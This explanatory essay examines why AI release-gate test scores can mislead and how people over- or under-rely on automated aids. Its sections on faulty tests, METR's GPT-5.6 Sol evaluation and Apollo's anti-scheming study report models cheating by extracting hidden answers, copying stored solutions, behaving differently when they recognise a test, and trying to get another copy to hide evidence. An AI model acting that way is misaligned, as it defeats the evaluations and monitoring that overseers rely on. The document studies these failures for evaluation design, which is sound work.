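A release gate works only if the test result behind it means what staff think it means. A score can mislead a release team even when staff calculate it correctly and display it honestly. The test may be faulty, the result may depend on a debatable scoring choice, the model may have recognised the test, or the test may have been too easy to show differences between models.

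### A faulty test

SWE-bench Pro is a widely used set of programming tasks. A model reads a description of a change that a real software project once needed and writes the code, which hidden tests then check. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older set that had become contaminated, meaning that models had probably seen some of its tasks in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

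The faults can make scores too low or too high. Some hidden tests require a detail that the description never mentioned, so they reject code that works. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Which fault is more dangerous depends on the gate. If a company must add safeguards once a model becomes capable enough, a score that is too low can lead it to release the model without them. An inflated score is more dangerous when the gate is meant to establish that a coding assistant is good enough to sell, because the company may release one that isn't.

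Frontier models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 75 of those passes must have come on broken tasks. Lax tests probably explain some of them, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

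OpenAI's audit is also a good example of people checking an aid. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgement and marked 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They marked 249 as broken. The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

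The engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged, so the audit provides little information about faults in the other 445. A company checking its own tests could avoid this gap by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged questions, which should include some the model passed. If the insurer's engineers investigate only answers marked wrong, they may find the question whose stored answer gives last year's excess, but they will miss the one that accepts any answer containing the word "excess".

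### One set of runs, three results

Even with sound tasks, someone has to decide what counts as solving them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

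| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure or a success means guessing whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

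Suppose a developer had a gate that required extra safeguards for models measured above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the standard method but not under either alternative. The standard method also makes a model look less capable the more it cheats, so a model that cheats often could pass a capability gate that a better behaved model with the same skills would fail.

As with the weights on a dashboard, it would help to show decision-makers all three results and how many attempts each one reclassifies. They could then ask someone to read the cheating attempts and judge how close the model came to an honest solution.

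### A model that recognises the test

A safety test is supposed to predict how a model will behave with real users. If the model can detect that it is being tested, a good result may show only how it behaves during tests.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to train two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In one of them, o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and these figures don't show how much.

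The problem persists in newer models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not give a rate to compare with the 2025 results, and such a rate would miss any cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down.

A larger test won't solve this. Under the rule of three, more trials without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but only if the trials resemble real use, and a model that recognises one test may recognise all 3,000. Records of real use are better evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of how its employees used the model had caught it misbehaving, including trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Because the misbehaviour was fairly overt, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse.

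METR said it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A dashboard that turns green as incidents fall would instead suggest to reviewers that the risk has fallen. Both interpretations can be reasonable, and reviewers can't tell which is right from the number of incidents. According to METR, they can't tell from a traditional pre-release test either, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

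### A test that is too easy

A test is saturated, and no longer useful, when the models being compared can do nearly everything in it. If two versions of the insurer's assistant each answer 99% of the stored questions correctly, the test can't show which version handles a difficult claim better.

METR has been running out of difficult test tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Five tasks are too few to compare models at that level. Suppose one model solves 70% of such tasks and another solves 50%, and each gets one attempt at the five. If the attempts are independent, the better model will tie or lose about 36% of the time.

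Saturation is a particular problem for a gate meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A low score on a well-made test is some evidence that the capability is missing, but a nearly perfect score on an easy test does not show whether the model is just below the threshold or far beyond it. The company then needs harder tests or some other kind of evidence.

### Asking people instead

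METR considered none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This argument is sensible, but relying on the trend would work least well for a model that broke it, and a correct warning would matter most for such a model.

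Anthropic turned to its own staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, according to the system card (February 2026) in which the company reports its tests of the model. Those tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

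Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. None of them thought so, and the company based its determination mainly on this survey. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so colleagues can evidently have very different impressions of the same model.

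Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and got less reassuring answers (system card, April 2026). One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not discuss the question with the respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model. It still concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research.

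Discussing the answers can correct misunderstandings, since "drop-in replacement" is vague. But if a company goes back only to the people who said yes, the number of yes answers can only fall, even though people who said no may have misunderstood the question too. For a fair count, the company would have to question both groups in the same way and publish the answers from before and after the discussions.

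Employees who answer such surveys are judging their own company's product, which could bias their answers. A "yes" could delay a launch, and many of them may own shares in the company. Pride in the model might push some of them the other way, towards overrating it. Their unanimity doesn't rule out bias. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff, zero out of 16 would show only that no more than about 17% of staff would say yes, not whether the rest are right.

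Still, few outsiders could judge the model as well as these employees, who do the work that the threshold describes and have used the model for it. Their opinions would be more convincing if they answered anonymously and had to name specific tasks the model had failed. The company could also give outside researchers the same access and ask for their opinions.

Outside evaluators also face constraints. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

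### How far to trust a model grader

AI systems increasingly prepare the evidence that people judge. The simplest example is the model grader. For each test question, the insurer's software sends the grader the question, the assistant's answer, the relevant policy clause and an instruction such as "mark this as a failure if the answer states a term that is not in the clause". The grader returns a verdict and usually a short reason, and the software adds up the verdicts.

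Developers usually check a grader by having people score a sample of the same answers. For their public risk dashboard, Emmerson and colleagues had two model graders score responses independently, then compared the results with scores from two human raters who could not see the graders' scores. Kappa values ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, and the graders agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

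The formula for kappa uses the observed share of agreement, p, and the share expected by chance, c:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Correcting for chance helps when failures are rare, but a grader with a good kappa can still miss many failures. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 4,000 answers contain an invented policy term. The grader catches 32 of them, misses 8 and wrongly flags 8 good answers. It agrees with a perfect human rater on 99.6% of the answers, and chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about 0.80. Yet the grader has missed a fifth of the failures. A release team should therefore ask for the miss rate on serious failures as well as the overall agreement.

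Agreement between the grader and human raters also doesn't show that they are right. If the insurer changed its flood cover in March and neither the raters nor the grader has that information, they can both accept the same wrong answer. Agreement measured on last year's assistant may not hold for a new one that writes longer, more persuasive answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the graders Emmerson and colleagues used, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, and they don't explain why. If a grader tends to refuse the most harmful responses, its agreement figure will leave out the cases that matter most, so the team should have a person review every response the grader refuses to score.

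### People who audit with AI assistance

A model grader works on a fixed set of questions, but AI can also help people look for new failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping assistant misbehave. Most of the students had never done this kind of work. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with three AI agents, and the order varied between students. One agent suggested messages to try, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report.

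With the agents' help, students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing with or without help. Students also tried a wider range of approaches, averaging 3.3 instead of 2.5. Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9% against 4.4%), perhaps because they had picked up ideas from the suggestions. But some students complained that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

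However, the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted session an AI system pointed out failures to them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect a change in judgement rather than better attacks. They suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

The students accepted most of what the agents gave them. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

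The students counted only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts as successful, but they rated 133 as high or critical in severity, compared with 35 of 248 when they worked alone. So at least 82 assisted attempts received a serious rating even though the student did not count them as successful. A manager who saw only the severity ratings would get an alarming picture of the shopping assistant, and much of that picture could have come from the detector.

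Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to reason with and doing part of the reasoning for them. A student given a suggested message still has to try it and see what happens, while a student given a finished verdict can only accept or reject it. OpenAI's engineers, who had to judge each programming task before they saw the automated analysis, disagreed with it much more than these students disagreed with the detector. Judging first may be one reason, but the engineers were also experienced professionals, while the students were racing through a classroom exercise.

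The researchers then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. They needed more than a list of failures to act on. They wanted to know what the audit had covered, and one asked who had taken part and what "safety" included. Another asked whether the model had failed or the product lacked a filter, because the two need different repairs. They also wanted to rerun successful attacks under the same conditions after a fix, to see whether it had worked.

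They disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most frequent failures, another started with the most severe, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems no matter how rare they were. A single ranking chosen by the dashboard's designers would have suited at most one of them.

The practitioners also wanted to check the auditing agents. They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies, and one worried that generated messages would "converge upon averages". If the shopping assistant shows fewer failures in June than in May, it may have improved, or someone may have changed the detector. Park and colleagues recommend recording the version of every agent along with what the auditor accepted or changed. Four people from one industry can't establish what all release teams need, but meeting these requests takes little effort compared with fixing the wrong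 thing.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to use AI to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. According to internal documents, a product team would now fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team would then check for itself that it had met them. Humans would still review some features, but no longer by default.

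Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited them. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that product teams are judged partly on how quickly they launch and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

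In an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write the rules in advance and software applies them, and that a person takes over whenever the software flags an issue or no rule covers the case. But he confirmed that the process includes the questionnaire and the instant decision.

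The two accounts differ less than they seem to. People can decide the policy by writing a rule about deleting data, but if software then applies that rule to 5,000 products, nobody may have looked at a given product. That is fine if the rule fits the product and the questionnaire is accurate. But, as with PASTA, the software has no way to use information that the product team leaves out.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* gives the reported number of cuts as more than 100, and CPO Magazine wrote that they included staff responsible for privacy compliance and AI safety.

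By March 2026, Meta was describing AI as the core of the programme. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI fills in documents, scans product proposals for problems and, in most cases, does "a first pass", while experts double-check its work and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta aims to make manual processes the fallback. Protti also says that AI strengthens human judgement rather than replacing it.

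There is a good case for this. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts who used to spend hours on intake forms may now have time for difficult products. Software can also catch a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is easier to fix. But experts who double-check the software's first pass start from its conclusions, and with fewer colleagues they may have less time to reach their own.

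Whether the reviews have become better or worse depends mostly on how many risks the software misses. Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year, the software decides 90% of them, and 1% of those decisions overlook a serious risk. These invented figures would mean 270 flawed approvals a year. Experts who thoroughly re-examined 500 randomly chosen approvals would expect to find about five flawed ones, enough to reveal a problem. Protti writes that the results are clear, but gives neither an error rate nor the number of decisions that experts have reversed.

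## How people rely on automated advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes when they double-check its work, first in flight simulators and later in hospitals. People with a good automated aid usually do better overall than people without one, but they are worse at spotting the cases where the aid fails. Those cases matter most to a release team, because the engineers have probably already fixed the faults that the tests caught.

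### Students in a flight simulator

The best-known experiment is reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on her group's research.

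Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge moved into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

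Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not flag (omission errors), while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (commission errors), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

| Events | Number | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
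| Aid was silent | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 3.92 | about 0 |
| Total | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid was useful, since it cut the total number of errors by almost a third. But more than half of the remaining errors came from the 12 events where it had failed, and students without an aid handled those events almost perfectly. Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how much harm each error does. If an error on those 12 events does k times as much harm as any other, the aid is worth having only if:

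4.97 + 6.36k < 16.15 + 0.18k

This holds when k is below about 1.8. In a release review k could easily be higher, because companies often monitor a launched system for the same faults they tested for, so a fault the tests missed may go unnoticed for longer.

The students relied on the aid to know when to act, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A manager who says she doesn't much trust the dashboard may therefore still check only what it flags.

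Like the students, a release reviewer has an aid that is usually right. The students could check theirs at a glance against gauges that never failed, but the reviewer has to ask an engineer for the underlying answers and judge them herself. She also has hours rather than seconds to decide, and doesn't have to hold a joystick steady at the same time.

### Busy people and hard checks

Divided attention is one cause of overreliance on automated aids. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an aid too little because one assumes it is working. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions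 prevented automation bias.

A head of claims who reads the dashboard between two other meetings is in much the same position as the students. Giving her a free afternoon might not solve the problem. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis, when it was hard to check whether the aid was right. Their evidence was patchy, as few of the studies reported a significance test against people without an aid. But a release decision is more like diagnosis from mixed evidence than like watching gauges, and checking a dashboard score can mean reading hundreds of answers.

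Experience helps people somewhat when automated advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

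| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist a wrong suggestion, but when given one they still chose the wrong rating more than half the time. The figures overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Radiologists given no suggestion would probably have scored somewhere in between.

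Much like the ten correct suggestions the radiologists saw at the start, ten updates in a row that pass with a green dashboard and cause no trouble give reviewers little reason to doubt the eleventh. But a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long, and a dashboard that is wrong less often gives reviewers even less practice at catching its errors. Unlike the radiologists, a release committee can also ask for more evidence before it decides.

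Other medical studies mostly find that automated aids help on average but introduce new errors. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) point out that most studies of clinical decision support show better performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the errors these systems can introduce. In a later experiment, described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes.

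### Why people also reject good advice

Some experiments have found that people give up too quickly on a good automated aid. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants chose whether to base a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

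Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimates. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from people. Researchers commonly measure how far advice moves someone as follows:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

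If a reviewer at the insurer expects the assistant to get 6% of answers wrong, sees 2% on the dashboard and settles on 3%, her weight on the advice is (3 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the dashboard, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. Participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

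Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm fail, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had not. The two sets of results also differ in what people were comparing the algorithm with. People seem to find an algorithm more attractive when the alternative is a stranger's opinion rather than their own, especially if they are experts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat overreliance and aversion as opposite failures to match trust to an aid's real accuracy, and say researchers still don't fully understand why either extreme is so common.

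People can have a low opinion of an automated aid and still let it direct their attention. The students in Skitka's experiment saw their aid fail and rated it as less reliable than it was. Under algorithm aversion, they should then have ignored it, but they still relied on it. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make a single, deliberate decision about whether to use a model. Skitka's students already had the aid running and had to decide every few seconds whether to look elsewhere as well.

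Release teams could learn to dispute a dashboard's red results too often and accept its green ones too readily. Engineers may trace a wrong block to a badly written test question within a week, while a wrong pass can stay hidden much longer, so staff would see many false alarms and very few misses. Nobody appears to have tested this on release staff, but a company could check its own records by counting how often reviewers ask for the evidence behind red and green results.

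### Are people and AI better together?

Experiments on reliance often compare people with an aid to people without one. A company also needs to know whether the combination does better than the aid would on its own, since otherwise it might do better to leave the person out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured all three. These gave 370 effect sizes, which the researchers expressed as Hedges' g:

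g ≈ (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect is small by the usual conventions, and it varied greatly with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it alone.

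| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images | +0.19 (not significant) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The difference between decision and creation tasks was significant, although only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can hand over to AI, such as filling in standard passages of a document. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

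Choosing when to rely on automated advice is difficult. In one set of experiments, people and an AI each tried to identify birds in photographs and spot fake hotel reviews.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the bird photographs (1 − 0.27 × 0.19) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). People who knew birds got most of the way to that limit because they could tell when the AI was wrong. On the reviews, people alone were only slightly more accurate than chance, and they overruled the AI often enough to end up less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

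In a later study of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone, and the loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight outliers. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage, so errors may remain. Still, the overall pattern was the same with newer and more capable systems.

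A decision to release, restrict or hold a model is a decision task, so the negative average is the relevant one. But that average compares the combination with whichever performer does better alone, and nobody has measured whether that would be a release committee or its dashboard. The answer probably varies within a single review. The insurer's tests are likely to give a better estimate than the head of claims of how often the assistant misquotes an excess, but she may be far better at recognising an answer that would upset a bereaved customer. Most dashboards also don't recommend whether to release, restrict or hold the model. An advisory gate that recommends "release" is much closer to the aids in these experiments than a screen that reports a score for flood claims.

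### Experts and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive than a wrong number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the clinical studies it covers tested directly. Experiments with professionals have found both overreliance and underreliance on these models.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 without instruction and 60% of those who had first received some instruction in using it. On other tasks, which did not look very different but suited the model, the consultants who used it worked faster and did better work.

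In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors made less use of good advice than they could have. Their median score on a set of written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. Some of that gap may reflect the researchers' more careful prompts, but the doctors evidently underestimated how well GPT-4 could diagnose the cases.

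Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a typical user can gain more by following them but gets less practice at noticing mistakes. A release reviewer who asks a language model to summarise 4,000 test results resembles the consultants more than the doctors. The summary will usually be fine, but the reviewer has no obvious sign of when it isn't.

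### Reminders and training

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check automated advice. Skitka tested several versions of this in a second experiment with 144 students. One group heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, another heard that they must, and a third learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

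Neither the prompt nor the order to verify made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the bias did better, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. That is understandable, because in those cases there was no instruction to make them suspicious.

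Many release forms have a line such as "I confirm that I have reviewed the results". This is similar to the "Verify" prompt and will probably have as little effect. Spending an hour showing reviewers real cases where the dashboard was wrong seems a better use of their time, but it would help mostly with misleading scores and much less with tests that nobody ran.

### Judging first and forced reflection

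A stronger remedy is to make people think before they see the aid's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice to appear, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People disliked the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

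Judging first also makes people less willing to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, but they were not slower.

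Whether reviewers do better by judging a case before they see an aid's advice depends on how accurate the aid is. In an invented example, the aid is right in 95 of 100 cases, and judging first lowers the share of wrong advice that a reviewer follows from 60% to 40% and the share of right advice from 98% to 95%. She avoids one error (5 × 0.20) but makes almost three new ones (95 × 0.03), so she does worse overall. If the aid were right in only 80 cases, she would avoid four errors and make 2.4 new ones, so she would do better.

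The radiologists had to settle on a reading, but a release team can investigate a disagreement, which would turn most of the new errors in the example into delays. Judging first is therefore more attractive for a release than for reading X-rays. It also adds little work for a reviewer who sees a few important models a year, though it would add a lot for a team that ships changes every day.

The insurer could also compare reviewers' written first views with what they thought after seeing the dashboard, and calculate their weight on advice. If it is close to 1 for every reviewer and every result, the reviewers are adopting the dashboard's assessment and not giving the insurer a second opinion.

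### Explanations and finer detail

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor statements of an AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people performed with its help, though developers often hope that explanations will help people catch its mistakes. In a 2026 analysis of generative AI, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This was one of many comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

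Both results could be true, because an explanation that makes people follow an aid more often will improve their scores if the aid is usually right, even if it doesn't help them notice when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. People were less complacent when they put more effort into checking, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt users to verify the advice themselves.

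For a dashboard, this favours linking to the model's actual answers over including a paragraph that explains a score of 0.8. A reviewer can disagree with an answer, but can do little with the explanation except believe it or not. Showing several scores instead of one total may also help. BrainFacts mentions a hiring study in which people were less prone to automation bias when the software rated candidates on several factors than when it gave each candidate one overall score. Hiring and release decisions both require weighing different qualities against each other, but a recruiter can compare a candidate with dozens of others, while a release committee usually has only the previous version for comparison.

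### Adding a second reader

A company might add a second reviewer if the first follows the aid too readily. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram for this reason. The benefit depends on the correlation between the two readers' misses, which is r in the earlier arithmetic.

Skitka had half of the crews in the second experiment work in pairs. The co-pilot also watched the screen while doing multiplication problems to simulate other duties. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Yet pairs did not do significantly better than people on their own at noticing unannounced events or resisting wrong instructions. Either the co-pilots paid too little attention to the screen, or they overlooked the same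 events as the pilots because both were waiting for the same aid. Skitka adds that a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

Some release committees will do better than these pairs because their members have different expertise and may have prepared separately, but committees that look at one slide together probably won't. The second reader is also likely to know what the first one decided, which the co-pilots often did not. For a privacy lawyer reviewing a release, the green dashboard and the head of claims' earlier approval are both reasons to stop checking. Hiding the first reader's decision until the second has recorded one takes only some coordination.

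*Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, takes the same view of crews, based on earlier research. It also notes that making people responsible for accuracy did reduce automation bias in flight simulations.

### Giving people a different job

All of these remedies leave the person and the aid answering the same question. The alternative is to divide the work between them. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant (g = 0.22). By 2026 there were more such experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results than either people alone or the better of the two. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments,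 since teams that divide the work may differ in other ways.

The idea suits release work because automated tests and people are good at noticing different things. The insurer could leave the 4,000 stored questions to the software and ask the head of claims to spend her hour on what those questions don't cover, such as last month's change to the flood policy or a customer too upset to explain what happened. She would have no green cell to agree with, because no test has covered those conversations. But she would need an accurate list of what the tests cover, which most readers of VERA's dashboard could not work out.

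## When overriding an aid improves the decision

However a company divides the work, its staff will sometimes disagree with its test results. The head of claims may want to hold back an assistant whose dashboard is green, or release one that failed the advisory gate. Either decision would override the aid, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often overrides help.

### The case for following the rule

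In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared forecasts based on an expert's overall judgement (the clinical method) with forecasts from a formula that combines the facts in a fixed way (the statistical method). The formulas usually did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In many of the others the two did about equally well, and the experts were clearly better in only a few.

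The formulas can be crude. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared two ways of predicting how well psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon would do. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the students a few years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

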